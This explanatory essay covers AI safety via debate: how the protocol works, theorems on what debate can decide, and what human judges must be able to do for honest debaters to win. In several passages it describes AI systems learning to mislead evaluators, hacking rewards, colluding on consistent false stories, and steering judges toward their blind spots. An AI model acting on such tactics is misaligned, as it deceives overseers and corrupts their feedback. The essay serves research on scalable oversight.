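# Why AI debate's safety guarantee rests on empirical facts about human judges

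## What is AI debate, and what is it meant to guarantee?

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that their human supervisors can neither answer nor check unaided. Two AI systems argue for answers to a question, a person reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the training rewards the system that won. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) set out the idea in *AI safety via debate*. They hoped that honesty would be the best way to win, so that a person of ordinary ability could supervise systems far more capable than any person.

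That hope depends on how well people judge arguments. A year later, Irving and Askell (2019) argued in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that debate could reward convincing falsehoods if people are poor judges, and that only experiments with people can show how well they judge. They proposed starting these experiments immediately, with human debaters in place of AI systems, which could not yet argue in ordinary language. In its announcement of the paper, also titled *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), OpenAI said it planned to hire social scientists full time.

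Debate is a form of scalable oversight, the field that looks for ways to supervise AI systems on tasks people cannot check unaided. The meaning of "scalable oversight" has shifted. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites a 2016 definition, making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight, and a 2022 definition, supervising systems that may outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) ask how to give accurate training supervision on tasks too complex for people to understand and verify. Debate is a response to this later, harder problem, in which supervisors lack competence more than time.

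Debate remains a research proposal. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate as a training signal, though the judge was a weaker AI model. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

### Why a person's approval is not enough

The standard way to teach an AI system what people want is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare or rate the system's outputs, and training makes the kind of output they prefer more likely. This works as long as the raters can recognise a good output.

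Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how much they demand of the supervisor. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a photograph or steering a robotic gripper to a block. They can judge other tasks without being able to perform them. Few people could work the joints of an unfamiliar robot to make it do a backflip, but anyone can see whether it did one. In the hardest tasks, the supervisor cannot tell good work from bad even after seeing it, because the behaviour is too hard to follow or the flaw is too subtle. One example, from Irving and Askell, is whether an injury amounts to medical malpractice, which may depend on details of medicine and law that the person answering has never learned.

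Rewarding approval fails predictably on such tasks, because a system rewarded for satisfying raters gains as much from an error they miss as from a correct answer. This can happen without any intent to deceive. Irving and Askell point out that a system that learns from human answers might have no notion of truth apart from what people call the best answer.

The size of the effect in ordinary training is much less certain than the logic behind it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained small language models on a stand-in for human approval, then gave evaluators three minutes to check an answer about a long story, or ten to check a computer program. After training, the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the stories and 18 on the programs, while the models' accuracy barely changed. But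 Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found serious faults. The reward model was not given the stories, and the training cut them so short that in 86 to 88% of cases the remaining text was not enough to work out the correct answer. When they repaired one of the three set-ups and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the model no longer gamed the reward. They did not repeat the part with human evaluators, and they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The original numbers are therefore a poor guide to how strong that incentive's effect is.

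Better answers can also become harder to check even when the reward doesn't depend on human approval. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model that answers questions about images purely for being correct, and its accuracy on their test rose from 61% to 77%. Ten people then looked at 100 erroneous image descriptions from each version of the model. They caught 70% of the errors from before training and 60% of those from after. Ten participants are too few to put much weight on the size of that gap, but the test scores suggest a cause. Training removed about 58% of the model's mistakes on questions where people spot errors easily and only about 36% on questions where people struggle, so the remaining errors are disproportionately ones a supervisor would miss.

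One remedy is to have an AI system point out flaws in the answer, but its criticism can be as hard to assess as the answer and can have flaws of its own, which somebody must then point out, and so on. Irving and colleagues present debate as the natural limit of this regress, in which two systems criticise each other until the remaining dispute is simple enough for a person to decide.

### The rules of the game

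In its basic form a debate runs as follows.

1. Both systems receive a question. It may come with material attached, such as "Should we interview Eve?" with her résumé and links to her past work.
2. Each system states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The systems take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A person reads the whole exchange and names the winner, following a plain instruction such as to choose whoever said the most useful true thing.
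5. Each system's training pushes it to win as often as possible.

The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, so each system always has a reason to expose the other. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both systems whenever both appear honest, but concluded that this makes matters worse, because the two could then settle on a consistent but false story and both collect the reward.

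The format resembles a trial, and OpenAI's 2018 blog post *AI safety via debate* compares the systems to expert witnesses arguing before a jury. But each debater chooses which answer to defend, so neither is assigned the wrong side, and it may agree with its opponent. A debater also needs to refute only one of its opponent's points, whereas competitive debaters lose marks for every argument they leave unanswered. Irving and colleagues suspected that judges might find this second rule unintuitive, and might keep believing an emotionally powerful point after another of that debater's points had proved misleading.

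The system trains by self-play, debating a copy of itself, so the two sides are equally strong and every improvement produces a tougher opponent. Programs such as AlphaZero learned Go and chess this way. Paying people to judge every practice debate would be too expensive, so the plan is to train another model to predict human verdicts and have it judge most of the debates, while people judge a sample.

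After training, the debates can stop. A user asks a question and the system answers, as in step 2. Any protection the user has comes from what the system learned while people were judging it.

### How one line of argument can stand for many

In the standard illustration, a person asks two AI systems, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska, but the person can't judge that answer on its own because they don't know whether a better destination exists. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the person leans towards it. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The person had forgotten about the passport and switches back to Alaska. Bob replies that expedited passport service takes only two weeks. Alice has nothing to add, so the person chooses Bali.

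The judge could have felt ready to decide at two points in this exchange, and at the second the verdict would have been wrong. The debate therefore continues until one side resigns because it no longer believes another statement could change the judge's mind, even if the judge already feels sure.

The exchange left out nearly everything relevant to the choice, including the beaches, the jet lag and the cost of the flight. A tree of every statement either side could make, with every possible reply branching off it, would be enormous, and the full reason why Bali is the better answer is spread over the whole tree. The debate followed a single path through it. Alice also loses on another path that Irving and Askell sketch, in which she objects that Bali is too hot, Bob replies that the traveller prefers too hot to too cold, Alice says that Alaska is pleasantly warm in summer, and Bob points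 out that it is January.

The judge does not need to see that second path. Alice wants to win, so if she is good at foreseeing how each objection would fare, she will choose the one most likely to succeed. When that objection fails, the judge can infer that the others would have failed too. The same inference works in Go. A beginner who can't tell whether a professional's opening move was good can still count the score at the end, and the result of one game between strong players is evidence about the opening.

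The judge's inference is reliable only if Alice can foresee which objection would win. If she is too weak a debater to do that, she picks a poor objection and loses without raising the one that would have won. The judge then draws the wrong conclusion, even though the debate seemed orderly.

The judge can also learn from what a debater leaves unchallenged. In the example, nobody verified that an expedited passport takes two weeks, but the person can accept the figure because Alice, who stood to gain by showing it was false, did not challenge it. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a toy version of the game, in which two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. The debaters may say anything about the photograph, true or false, but each may reveal only one pixel to the judge. If Alice claims that a certain pixel is green and Bob does not reveal it to prove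 her wrong, he has in effect admitted that she is right.

The rules have to be strict for this to work. Suppose Alice had responded to "Bali" by changing her answer to Hawaii. That would be helpful in conversation, but in the game she should lose, because Bali was already a sufficient reply to Alaska and she has abandoned the answer she was defending. Penalizing this trains a system to open with its best answer, and it keeps each debate to a single path short enough for a person to follow.

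### The claim everything depends on

The precise counterpart of "strong opponents" in game theory is an equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium), a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only its own. Two people playing rock-paper-scissors are at an equilibrium if both choose at random, but not if one always plays rock, because the other can do better by switching to paper. In debate, two honest systems are at an equilibrium if neither would win more often by starting to lie.

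Debate's safety guarantee depends on how the judge responds to a lie and its refutation. The central claim of Irving and colleagues is that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, they wrote, one can hope for three further things. At every equilibrium, both systems would try to tell the truth as convincingly as possible, looking for details and counterarguments the other had missed. Ordinary training methods would be able to approximate such an equilibrium. The resulting systems would also be about as capable as systems trained without safety measures, so developers would have little reason to avoid the method.

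Irving and Askell restate the first of these hopes as an explicit hypothesis that optimal play, by which they mean giving the argument most convincing to a human, results in true and useful answers. The central claim is therefore partly about people, because a refutation succeeds in this game only if the judge accepts it, which the word "harder" obscures. If a lie has a flawless rebuttal that doesn't convince people, the lie counts as unrefuted in training.

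The evidence available in 2018 did not cover that part. It consisted mainly of a mathematical analogy with an idealised judge, and one experiment in which the judge was a program that recognises handwritten digits from a few visible pixels. When shown six random pixels, the program named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Then two players, one arguing for the true digit and one for a false digit fixed in advance, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal, and the honest player won on 88.9% of the images. This large gain shows that selective evidence can favour an honest player. But the experiment had no human judge, and the players could not misreport a pixel, whereas a debater using words can make false claims.

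Irving and colleagues acknowledged that whether the central claim holds in any particular setting "is empirical". OpenAI told its wider readership that there was "no guarantee" of optimal play or of correct statements, and that people might be poor judges, either because they can't understand even the simplest disputed fact or because they believe what they want to believe.

The guarantee is therefore conditional. If human judges side with the honest debater when both sides argue as well as they can, and if training brings the systems close to an equilibrium, then the systems will give true and useful answers. The rules of debate do not ensure that judges will side with the honest debater. Training rewards honesty only when it wins, so if people reliably prefer some kind of false argument to its rebuttal, the same training would teach the systems to find and use it.

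## What do the theorems prove, and about what kind of judge?

The mathematical case for debate replaces the human judge with a computer program. Irving and colleagues did this to find out how much a judge of limited ability could learn from two debaters of unlimited ability. In theory it can learn a great deal, and later theorems show how to run the debates with far less computation. But each of these theorems assumes a reliable source of judgement.

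### What a limited judge can settle

Complexity theory sorts problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them. An algorithm counts as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. For a question 100 symbols long, an algorithm whose number of steps is the cube of the length takes a million steps. One whose number of steps is 2 to the power of the length takes about 10³⁰, which is too many to run in practice.

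Let the judge H be a polynomial-time program that reads some text and outputs yes or no. Which questions H can decide depends on how much help it gets.

With no help, H reads the question q and answers it. The yes-or-no problems that such a program can solve form the class P.

With one adviser, H only has to check a proposed solution. A delivery firm might want to know whether any route through 50 towns is shorter than 1,000 km. Finding one could take an enormous search, but once the adviser proposes a route x, H only has to add up the distances. The class NP consists of problems of this kind, where the answer to a question q is yes if there is an x for which H(q, x) outputs yes. *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, links this class to consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer unopposed.

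With two debaters, H can handle harder questions. Suppose the firm asks whether the shortest route crosses a certain bridge. Alice proposes a route x that crosses it, Bob replies with any route y, and H compares the two lengths. Alice can be sure of winning only if there is an x such that, for all y, H(q, x, y) outputs yes. In symbols, this is ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all".

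Each further move adds another ∃ or ∀. The problems debaters can settle in some fixed number of moves make up the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of moves can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate reaches PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, and the outcome of a deterministic simulation that runs for exponentially many steps. Most computer scientists believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

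These levels correspond to the kinds of task that Irving and colleagues distinguish. P corresponds to tasks that people can demonstrate, NP to tasks that they can judge but not demonstrate, and the higher levels to tasks that they cannot judge unaided. By this analogy, debate lets the same supervisor train a system on much harder questions.

### The theorem and its proof

Irving and colleagues prove that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many moves gives the correct answer.

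The proof takes two steps. A standard textbook result provides the first. For every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time program H, and a number of moves n that is polynomial in the length of the question, such that the correct answer to q is yes exactly when

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … ∃xₙ₋₁ H(q, x₀, x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

The second step is to read this formula as a debate. Alice argues for yes and chooses x₀, x₂ and so on. Bob argues for no and chooses x₁, x₃ and so on. If the formula is true, Alice can choose an opening x₀, and then a reply to each of Bob's moves, so that H outputs yes whatever Bob says. If the formula is false, Bob can reply to each of Alice's moves so that H outputs no whatever she says. The debater with the correct answer therefore wins under optimal play.

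Most of the proof is in the textbook result, which relies on repeated halving. A computer with m bits of memory has roughly 2ᵐ possible states, so a computation that ever finishes does so within about that many steps. Alice claims that the computation ends in "yes" and states what the memory contains at the halfway point. If she is lying about the end, at least one half of the run she describes contains a mistake, and Bob picks that half. Alice then states what the memory contains at the midpoint of that half, and Bob chooses again. After about m rounds, they disagree about a single step, which H can check. With 1,000 bits of memory, about 1,000 rounds are enough to narrow a run of up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps to one step.

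The converse also holds, because a computer can work out who wins such a game by exploring one line of play at a time and remembering only the current line. This may take exponential time, but it needs little memory. Debates of this kind therefore decide exactly the problems in PSPACE.

This mathematics is older than AI safety. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) trace the idea of all-powerful provers persuading a polynomial-time verifier back to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines. Irving and colleagues added the proposal that such a game could be used to train AI systems.

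### Counting the primes up to 100

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with prime numbers. A computer can easily test whether one number is prime, but counting all the primes in a huge range is hard. A small range is enough to show how the debate goes.

There are 25 primes up to 100. Alice claims there are 26, because she counts 91 as prime. At each step she must divide the range in dispute into two parts and say how many primes each contains. Bob then picks the part whose count he says is wrong.

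| Range in dispute | True count | Alice's count | How Alice divides it | Bob's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 25 | 26 | 15 in 1–50, 11 in 51–100 | 51–100 |
| 51–100 | 10 | 11 | 6 in 51–75, 5 in 76–100 | 76–100 |
| 76–100 | 4 | 5 | 2 in 76–88, 3 in 89–100 | 89–100 |
| 89–100 | 2 | 3 | 2 in 89–94, 1 in 95–100 | 89–94 |
| 89–94 | 1 | 2 | 2 in 89–91, 0 in 92–94 | 89–91 |
| 89–91 | 1 | 2 | 1 at 89, 1 in 90–91 | 90–91 |
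| 90–91 | 0 | 1 | 0 at 90, 1 at 91 | 91 |

The judge checks seven additions and then tests a single number. Since 91 = 7 × 13, it is not prime, and Alice loses.

Putting the extra prime somewhere else doesn't help Alice. Her two figures must add up to the total she is defending, so if the total is wrong, at least one figure is wrong, and Bob can dispute a wrong figure at each step. If she says 25 and gives the true count for each part, Bob can't win, because whichever part he disputes, the debate ends at a number that Alice has classified correctly.

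The amount of work the judge avoids grows quickly with the size of the range. A debate over the number of primes up to 2¹⁰⁰, a 31-digit number, takes 100 rounds. The fastest counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would take on the order of 2⁵⁰ steps, or about a quadrillion. The debaters have to do that work, but the judge does only 100 additions and one primality test.

### Where the person drops out

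The theorem applies to a given problem, with the judge H chosen to suit it. For counting primes, H tests primality; for Go, H checks the rules and counts the score. A developer who trains an AI system with debate instead has to work with the abilities a human judge already has, and needs to know which problems that judge can settle.

Optimal play in front of any fixed judge produces the answer that wins with that judge. Suppose H makes a single mistake and takes 91 for a prime, as many people would at a glance. Alice then wins by saying 26. If she says 25, the correct count, Bob steers the debate to 91, and the judge decides that she has missed a prime. This judge is right about 99 of the 100 numbers, so testing it on numbers drawn at random would reveal the mistake once in a hundred tries on average. Two optimal players reach the mistake every time, because one of them gains by steering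 the debate to it.

In their list of future work, Irving and colleagues say that the theorem models judges as "limited but free of error", and they call their complexity arguments "analogies only". Compared with a person, H has several advantages:

- It applies fixed criteria, written out in its code. People often cannot write theirs down, and Irving and colleagues warn that the result may not carry over when they can't.
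- It has no opinion about the question before the debate begins, whereas a person may already believe the false answer.
- It doesn't tire. A polynomial number of steps can still be very large, and H performs the last as reliably as the first. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate of 100 statements whose judge can follow only three at a time. The theorem survives this restriction, because a program can check each short stretch separately, but they suspect that people judging in this way would make more mistakes.
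- It is correct on every input, including whichever inputs an opponent would most like it to see.

Irving and colleagues infer from the theorem that there is some threshold of performance for human judges above which only the ability of the AI systems limits what debate can achieve. The proof doesn't show whether people are above that threshold, because it establishes that an adequate judge exists for each problem but not how far a judge can fall short before honesty stops being the winning strategy.

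### Making honesty affordable

The 2018 theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In practice, an honest system might be able to win some debates only by searching through every possible solution, which no real system can do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols that avoid this problem. They are "doubly efficient" because both the honest debater and the judge have a manageable amount of work.

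They also model human judgement as an oracle, which in complexity theory is a black box that answers any yes-or-no question in one step. A task is a set of instructions, some of which query the oracle. One of their examples is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. The instructions are to search the literature, discard every study with a clear methodological flaw, and analyse the rest statistically. People judge whether a flaw is "clear".

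Suppose following the instructions takes T steps, nearly all of which might require a human judgement. The basic theorem is that a debate can reach the same conclusion while consulting people a constant number of times, however large T is. The honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, only slightly more than the task itself takes, even if the opponent has unlimited computing power. In the 2018 scheme, the number of judgements could grow polynomially with T, and there was no limit on the honest debater's work.

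The protocol is short.

1. Alice carries out the instructions and writes down every step. Wherever they call for a human judgement, she writes down what she predicts people would answer.
2. Bob points to one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge looks only at that step and consults people if it turns on human judgement. If the step is right, Alice wins; if it is wrong, Bob wins.

If Alice's conclusion is wrong, at least one of her steps must be wrong, and Bob can find it by following the instructions himself. If all her steps are right, he has no error to point to. The human judges only the step Bob disputes, so the review would need one human judgement instead of 10,000. The protocol also works when Alice must first devise and justify the plan, because the instructions can begin with checking her justification.

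Treating human judgement as a black box makes the result harder to obtain. Complexity theorists had long known that a weak verifier can check the work of a single all-powerful prover on any problem in PSPACE. But their methods require the exact code of the computation being checked, which nobody has for human judgement, and the theorem fails in general when part of that computation is a black box. Brown-Cohen and colleagues showed that competition between two provers makes efficient checking possible again. This is progress on the first item in the list above, because nobody has to write down the criteria people apply.

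The theorem guarantees that debate reaches the conclusion people would have reached by checking everything themselves, with a tiny fraction of the effort. Whether that conclusion is true depends on the accuracy of their judgements, which debate does not improve. The model defines the correct conclusion as the one that the instructions lead to when the oracle answers every question along the way, so the oracle can't be wrong. Suppose most people mistake a sound but unfamiliar statistical method for a flaw. To win, Alice must predict that they will call a study that uses it flawed. If she defends the study, Bob points to that step, and the people whom the judge consults side with him.

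The model also assumes that the debaters can accurately predict what people would say. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may attribute too much power to the debaters. A prediction cannot replace the final human check, because Alice could misreport what she expects people to say. In the conference version of the paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) write that the judge must consult "actual humans" for assurance.

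### When people disagree

People often give different answers to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to an oracle whose answers are random, as if each came from a randomly chosen person. Alice now has to predict a proportion. She might claim that three quarters of people would call a certain study flawed. If Bob objects, the judge polls people about that study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

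Randomness gives a dishonest debater another way to cheat, which Irving and colleagues noticed in 2018 but left unsolved. If every step of a process is partly random, Alice could choose outcomes that are each plausible but together absurd, like a fair coin landing heads 100 times in a row. The new protocol prevents this by taking the choice away from her. At every step, each side contributes a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and drop any whole part, and the result determines whether the step comes out as yes or no, according to the probability Alice stated. As long as one side honestly picks its number at random, the other cannot influence the outcome.

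The extended theorem requires the task to tolerate small errors in the oracle. A number K measures the task's sensitivity to them. If every probability in the oracle shifts by at most some small amount, the probability that the whole task ends in "yes" may shift by at most K times that amount. The 2024 version contrasts two questions about yes-or-no answers collected from 1,000 people: what share said yes, and whether the number of yeses is odd or even. One misrecorded answer changes the share by a tenth of a percentage point but reverses the answer to the second question. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that there is little point in asking questions like the second when the answers come from people.

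Under this condition the honest side wins with a probability of at least 3/5, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that probability as close to 1 as desired. The number of human judgements is proportional to K², so it does not depend on T if K stays fixed. It can still be very large. With K = 1, the protocol has the judge collect about 20 million responses about the disputed step, because Alice's stated proportion must match the poll to within about a sixth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose these constants to make the proof work, and a practical scheme would presumably settle for much less precision. The result therefore describes how the number of judgements grows, but does not estimate how many a real debate would need.

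Random disagreement is also the easiest kind of unreliability in judges to deal with, because a large enough poll averages it out. Polling more people doesn't remove an error that most people share, and Alice's best prediction is then the proportion of people who will get the question wrong. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgement is "fallible in many ways", but they leave open whether their theorems would still hold if the oracle answered some questions wrongly. Later theory of human error addresses this problem.

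Another condition is that somebody must be able to write the whole task out in steps that people can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post from the same team, considers whether some tasks have no such steps. If human thought and AI systems are both computations, the steps exist in principle, because each can simulate the other with at most a polynomial slowdown. But there may be too many to write down, since a trained system may have learned shortcuts that people cannot follow. If it solves a problem in a million steps, and the version that people can judge takes the square of that, Alice would have to write down a trillion steps. Expanding only the steps that Bob disputes would avoid this, but it exposes the debate to obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw the honest side cannot locate.

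### How little the judge has to read

The constant in doubly-efficient debate is the number of times the protocol consults people. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) measures how much of the debate the judge has to read. It defines a problem's debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question and transcript combined, that a judge must read to decide every case correctly. The transcript itself can be any length.

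Their main theorem concerns problems for which this number grows no faster than the logarithm of n, the length of the question in bits. They prove that these problems are exactly the ones in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with the addition of a polynomial-length hint that is the same for all questions of a given length. So any problem that an efficient debate can settle can be settled with a judge who reads very little.

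The proof applies cross-examination to the judge's own computation. In any debate of the 2018 kind, the polynomial-time judge H can be written as a circuit of m logic gates, each of which combines two bits into one. After the original debate ends, Alice writes down the output of every gate in H, and so works out the verdict herself. Bob then points to a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs, or to the final output if it is in his favour. The new judge reads log₂ m bits for the number of the gate Bob chose, then three more for the gate's output and its two inputs. Since m is polynomial in n, the total, log₂ m + 3, is a fixed multiple of log n plus a constant.

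No judge can do much better. If a judge reads k bits, choosing each one based on those already read, the verdict can depend on at most 2ᵏ positions in total. If the correct answer depends on all n bits of the question, 2ᵏ must be at least n, so the judge must read at least log₂ n bits. Letting the judge choose positions at random lowers this minimum by at most three bits.

The judge needs few queries, but the number is not quite independent of the problem. For a question of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues put it at around 20, however hard the problem is. That figure is the minimum, log₂ of a million. Their upper bound grows with the size of the original judge, H. It is 23 queries if H has about a million gates and 43 if H has a trillion.

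In the 23-bit case, 20 of the bits only specify where the judge should look. The other three are the evidence, and the verdict depends on whether one gate computed its output correctly. This saves the judge a lot of time but leaves no margin for error, because no other evidence could outweigh a misreading of that gate.

The judge in this theorem is a deterministic machine that never misreads a bit. The debaters again have unlimited computing power, and the correct answer is the value of a mathematical function, which doesn't depend on human opinion. In that respect, the 2026 model is further from a human judge than the 2023 oracle model. A "query" here means reading one bit, so a developer can't use the theorem to work out how many minutes of a person's attention a debate would take. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list among their open problems how the number of queries would change if the judge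 also had to consult people about their values, and whether debates between actual language models would need similarly few queries.

The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* also treats human judgement as an oracle, as does the one that Li and colleagues proposed in October 2026 to improve on it. Li and colleagues prove that, for the class of problems they study, no protocol that uses human judgement purely as a black box can be substantially more efficient than theirs. They conclude that extending debate to more problems will require assumptions about the structure of human judgement.

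## What must be true of a human judge for honesty to win?

Unlike the judges in the theorems, human judges make mistakes, but many of these are harmless because the honest debater can point them out during the debate. A mistake is dangerous when a dishonest debater can exploit it to win even if the honest debater gives the best possible answer.

### The premise about judges

Take a question with one correct answer. Let L be a lie, meaning a false answer together with the whole case for it. Let R be an honest reply, meaning everything the honest debater says for the correct answer. Let p(L, R) be the probability that the judge picks the honest debater. The premise about judges is that

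min over L [ max over R p(L, R) ] > ½.

In the formula, the honest debater answers each lie with the reply most likely to win. The dishonest debater anticipates this and picks the lie whose best reply is least likely to win. The premise holds for the question if the judge still sides with the honest debater more than half the time.

The figure of one half comes from self-play, where two equally skilled honest copies of a system each win half their debates. If one copy switches to the lie L, it wins with probability 1 − p(L, R), so it does better only if p(L, R) is below one half. When the premise holds, no lie improves a copy's chance of winning against an opponent who knows the best reply.

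Suppose two systems debate whether a contract allows early cancellation, which it doesn't. The dishonest debater has three possible lies, and the honest debater has two possible replies. These invented figures show how often the judge sides with the honest debater.

| Lie | Reply: quote the clause | Reply: explain the legal term | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misquote a clause | 95% | 60% | 95% |
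| Leave out an exception | 80% | 50% | 80% |
| Read a legal term in its everyday sense | 30% | 40% | 40% |

If an experimenter picked lies at random and let the honest debater give its best reply, honesty would win about 72% of the time. But a system trained to win would learn to misread the legal term instead of picking lies at random. Honesty would then win only 40% of the time, so the premise fails.

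Average accuracy can also make a judge look worse than they are. Someone who sides with the honest debater 55% of the time, whatever the lie, has a lower average than the judge in the table but satisfies the premise. Adding judges widens the difference. If 101 people with that 55% chance vote independently, the majority is right about 84% of the time. With the 40% chance from the table's last row, that falls to about 2%. Irving and Askell note that majority voting can help or hurt in this way, which follows from Condorcet's jury theorem.

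The premise applies to each question separately, so the same person might satisfy it for questions about contracts but not for questions about vaccines.

### Three judges and the number 91

The debate over how many primes there are up to 100 ends with a dispute about a single number, and a dishonest debater will steer that dispute to 91. Suppose the judge is one of three people.

Carol doesn't trust her first impression. She divides 91 by 2, 3, 5 and 7, and finds that 7 goes into it 13 times. Dan is sure that 91 is prime, and nothing a debater says will change his mind. Erin also believes that 91 is prime, but if a debater writes "7 × 13 = 91", she does the multiplication and accepts that she was wrong.

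| Judge | Numbers up to 100 classified correctly without help | Verdict on 91 after seeing 7 × 13 | Count that wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carol | 100 | not prime | 25 (true) |
| Dan | 99 | prime | 26 (false) |
| Erin | 99 | not prime | 25 (true) |

A test without debaters can't distinguish Dan from Erin, because both get 99 numbers right and make the same mistake about the same number. In a debate, Dan always rewards the lie, whichever side tells it. Erin is biased too, but the honest debater can correct her by showing her the factors, which is enough for honesty to win in both cases.

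Carol needs no help with 91, but Erin depends on a debater who can find the factors and on rules that leave time to show them. If the debate ended as soon as it reached 91, Erin would give the same verdict as Dan. The value of max over R therefore depends on the protocol and the debaters as well as on the judge.

Erin's openness helps only because she checks the multiplication. If she accepted any factorisation a debater wrote down, a dishonest debater could persuade her that the prime number 97 is not prime by claiming that 97 = 7 × 13.

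### What the judge has to be able to do

Erin combines several abilities that don't always go together. Irving and colleagues discuss these abilities among their reasons for optimism and worry about debate.

The judge must be able to check some facts. Suppose two debaters see a coin land and the judge doesn't. One says heads, the other says tails, and nothing they add gives the judge a reason to believe either. Irving and colleagues therefore require that whatever the debaters reveal from the source material "cannot be a lie". In their image game, a debater reveals a pixel. In a debate about a long document, a debater could reveal a quoted sentence that the system reproduces exactly. Irving and Askell also include facts that the judge can look up or recognise as true once somebody states them. A few such facts may be enough, because strong debaters can narrow a large dispute down to one of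 them.

The judge must also be willing to give up a belief. Irving and colleagues ask what happens if Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts. People are prone to belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. This is a particular problem in debate, which follows only one line of argument. Suppose a judge thinks that a herbal medicine must be safe because it is natural, and also distrusts clinical trials. Bob cites a trial that found liver damage. Alice knows that the trial is sound and doesn't dispute it, so the debate never reaches why trials are trustworthy. Alice's silence should count as an admission that the trial is sound, but it doesn't persuade the judge, whose distrust of trials didn't come from Alice.

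Belief bias is stronger in some people than in others. Irving and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Stanovich and West that partly predicted it from cognitive ability and open-mindedness. They also cite Kahan, who reported in 2014 that people can score higher on science tests when the instructions emphasise what is known over what they personally believe. The evidence on how circumstances affect belief bias is less settled. Two of the studies they cite found that time pressure affects it, and one did not. Another found, counterintuitively, that strong negative emotions reduced it.

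The debaters would also learn to influence the judge's bias. An honest debater might open with an example that makes the judge less defensive, and a dishonest one might remind the judge how obvious the false belief has always seemed. Irving and colleagues expect such tactics to help if belief bias is easier to reduce than to increase, and to do harm otherwise, but they don't claim to know which is easier.

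A third ability is following a step of reasoning that contains unfamiliar words. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long. Alice claims to have found its first mistake, and the dispute narrows to four statements from category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. In simplified wording they are:

1. Any free functor from sets to groups is left adjoint to a forgetful functor.
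2. There is only one such forgetful functor.
3. A functor has only one left adjoint.
4. There is only one free functor from sets to groups.

Alice accepts statements 1 to 3 and rejects 4. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still follow the reasoning. The thing is the left adjoint of something, only one such something exists, and it has only one left adjoint, so the thing is unique. Alice loses, and she can't go back and attack statement 2, because she said 4 was the first mistake.

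The judge can check the pattern but can't tell whether each word keeps its meaning from line to line. Mathematicians use "only one" loosely here, since left adjoints are unique only up to isomorphism, which means there can be different versions with the same structure. The looseness is harmless in this argument, but in another a debater could use it to support a lie, and the judge would depend on the opponent to explain the change of meaning in plain terms. Irving and colleagues expected the example to leave readers "uneasy" and asked whether a debater could slip in a statement that looks logical but contains a hidden flaw. They worried more about concepts that people use skilfully but cannot define, because those give a judge no pattern to check.

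The fourth ability is to penalise a debater for an exposed falsehood, even when the rest of their case is persuasive. Suppose Alice gives five reasons to approve a drug, and Bob shows that the weakest one misreports a trial. In conversation, most people would disregard that reason and weigh the other four. In the game, one refuted point should be enough for Alice to lose. If the judge merely disregards the false reason, Alice risks little by including falsehoods, and Bob would need a separate debate for each of them.

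But strictness causes trouble when the evidence is probabilistic. Suppose a patient has even odds of having a disease, and a doctor then finds three independent symptoms, each twice as likely in people with the disease as in people without it. Together the symptoms raise the odds to 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 to 1, a probability of about 89%. Bob can truthfully object to each symptom that plenty of healthy people have it. A judge who treats each objection as a refutation discards all three symptoms and goes back to 50%.

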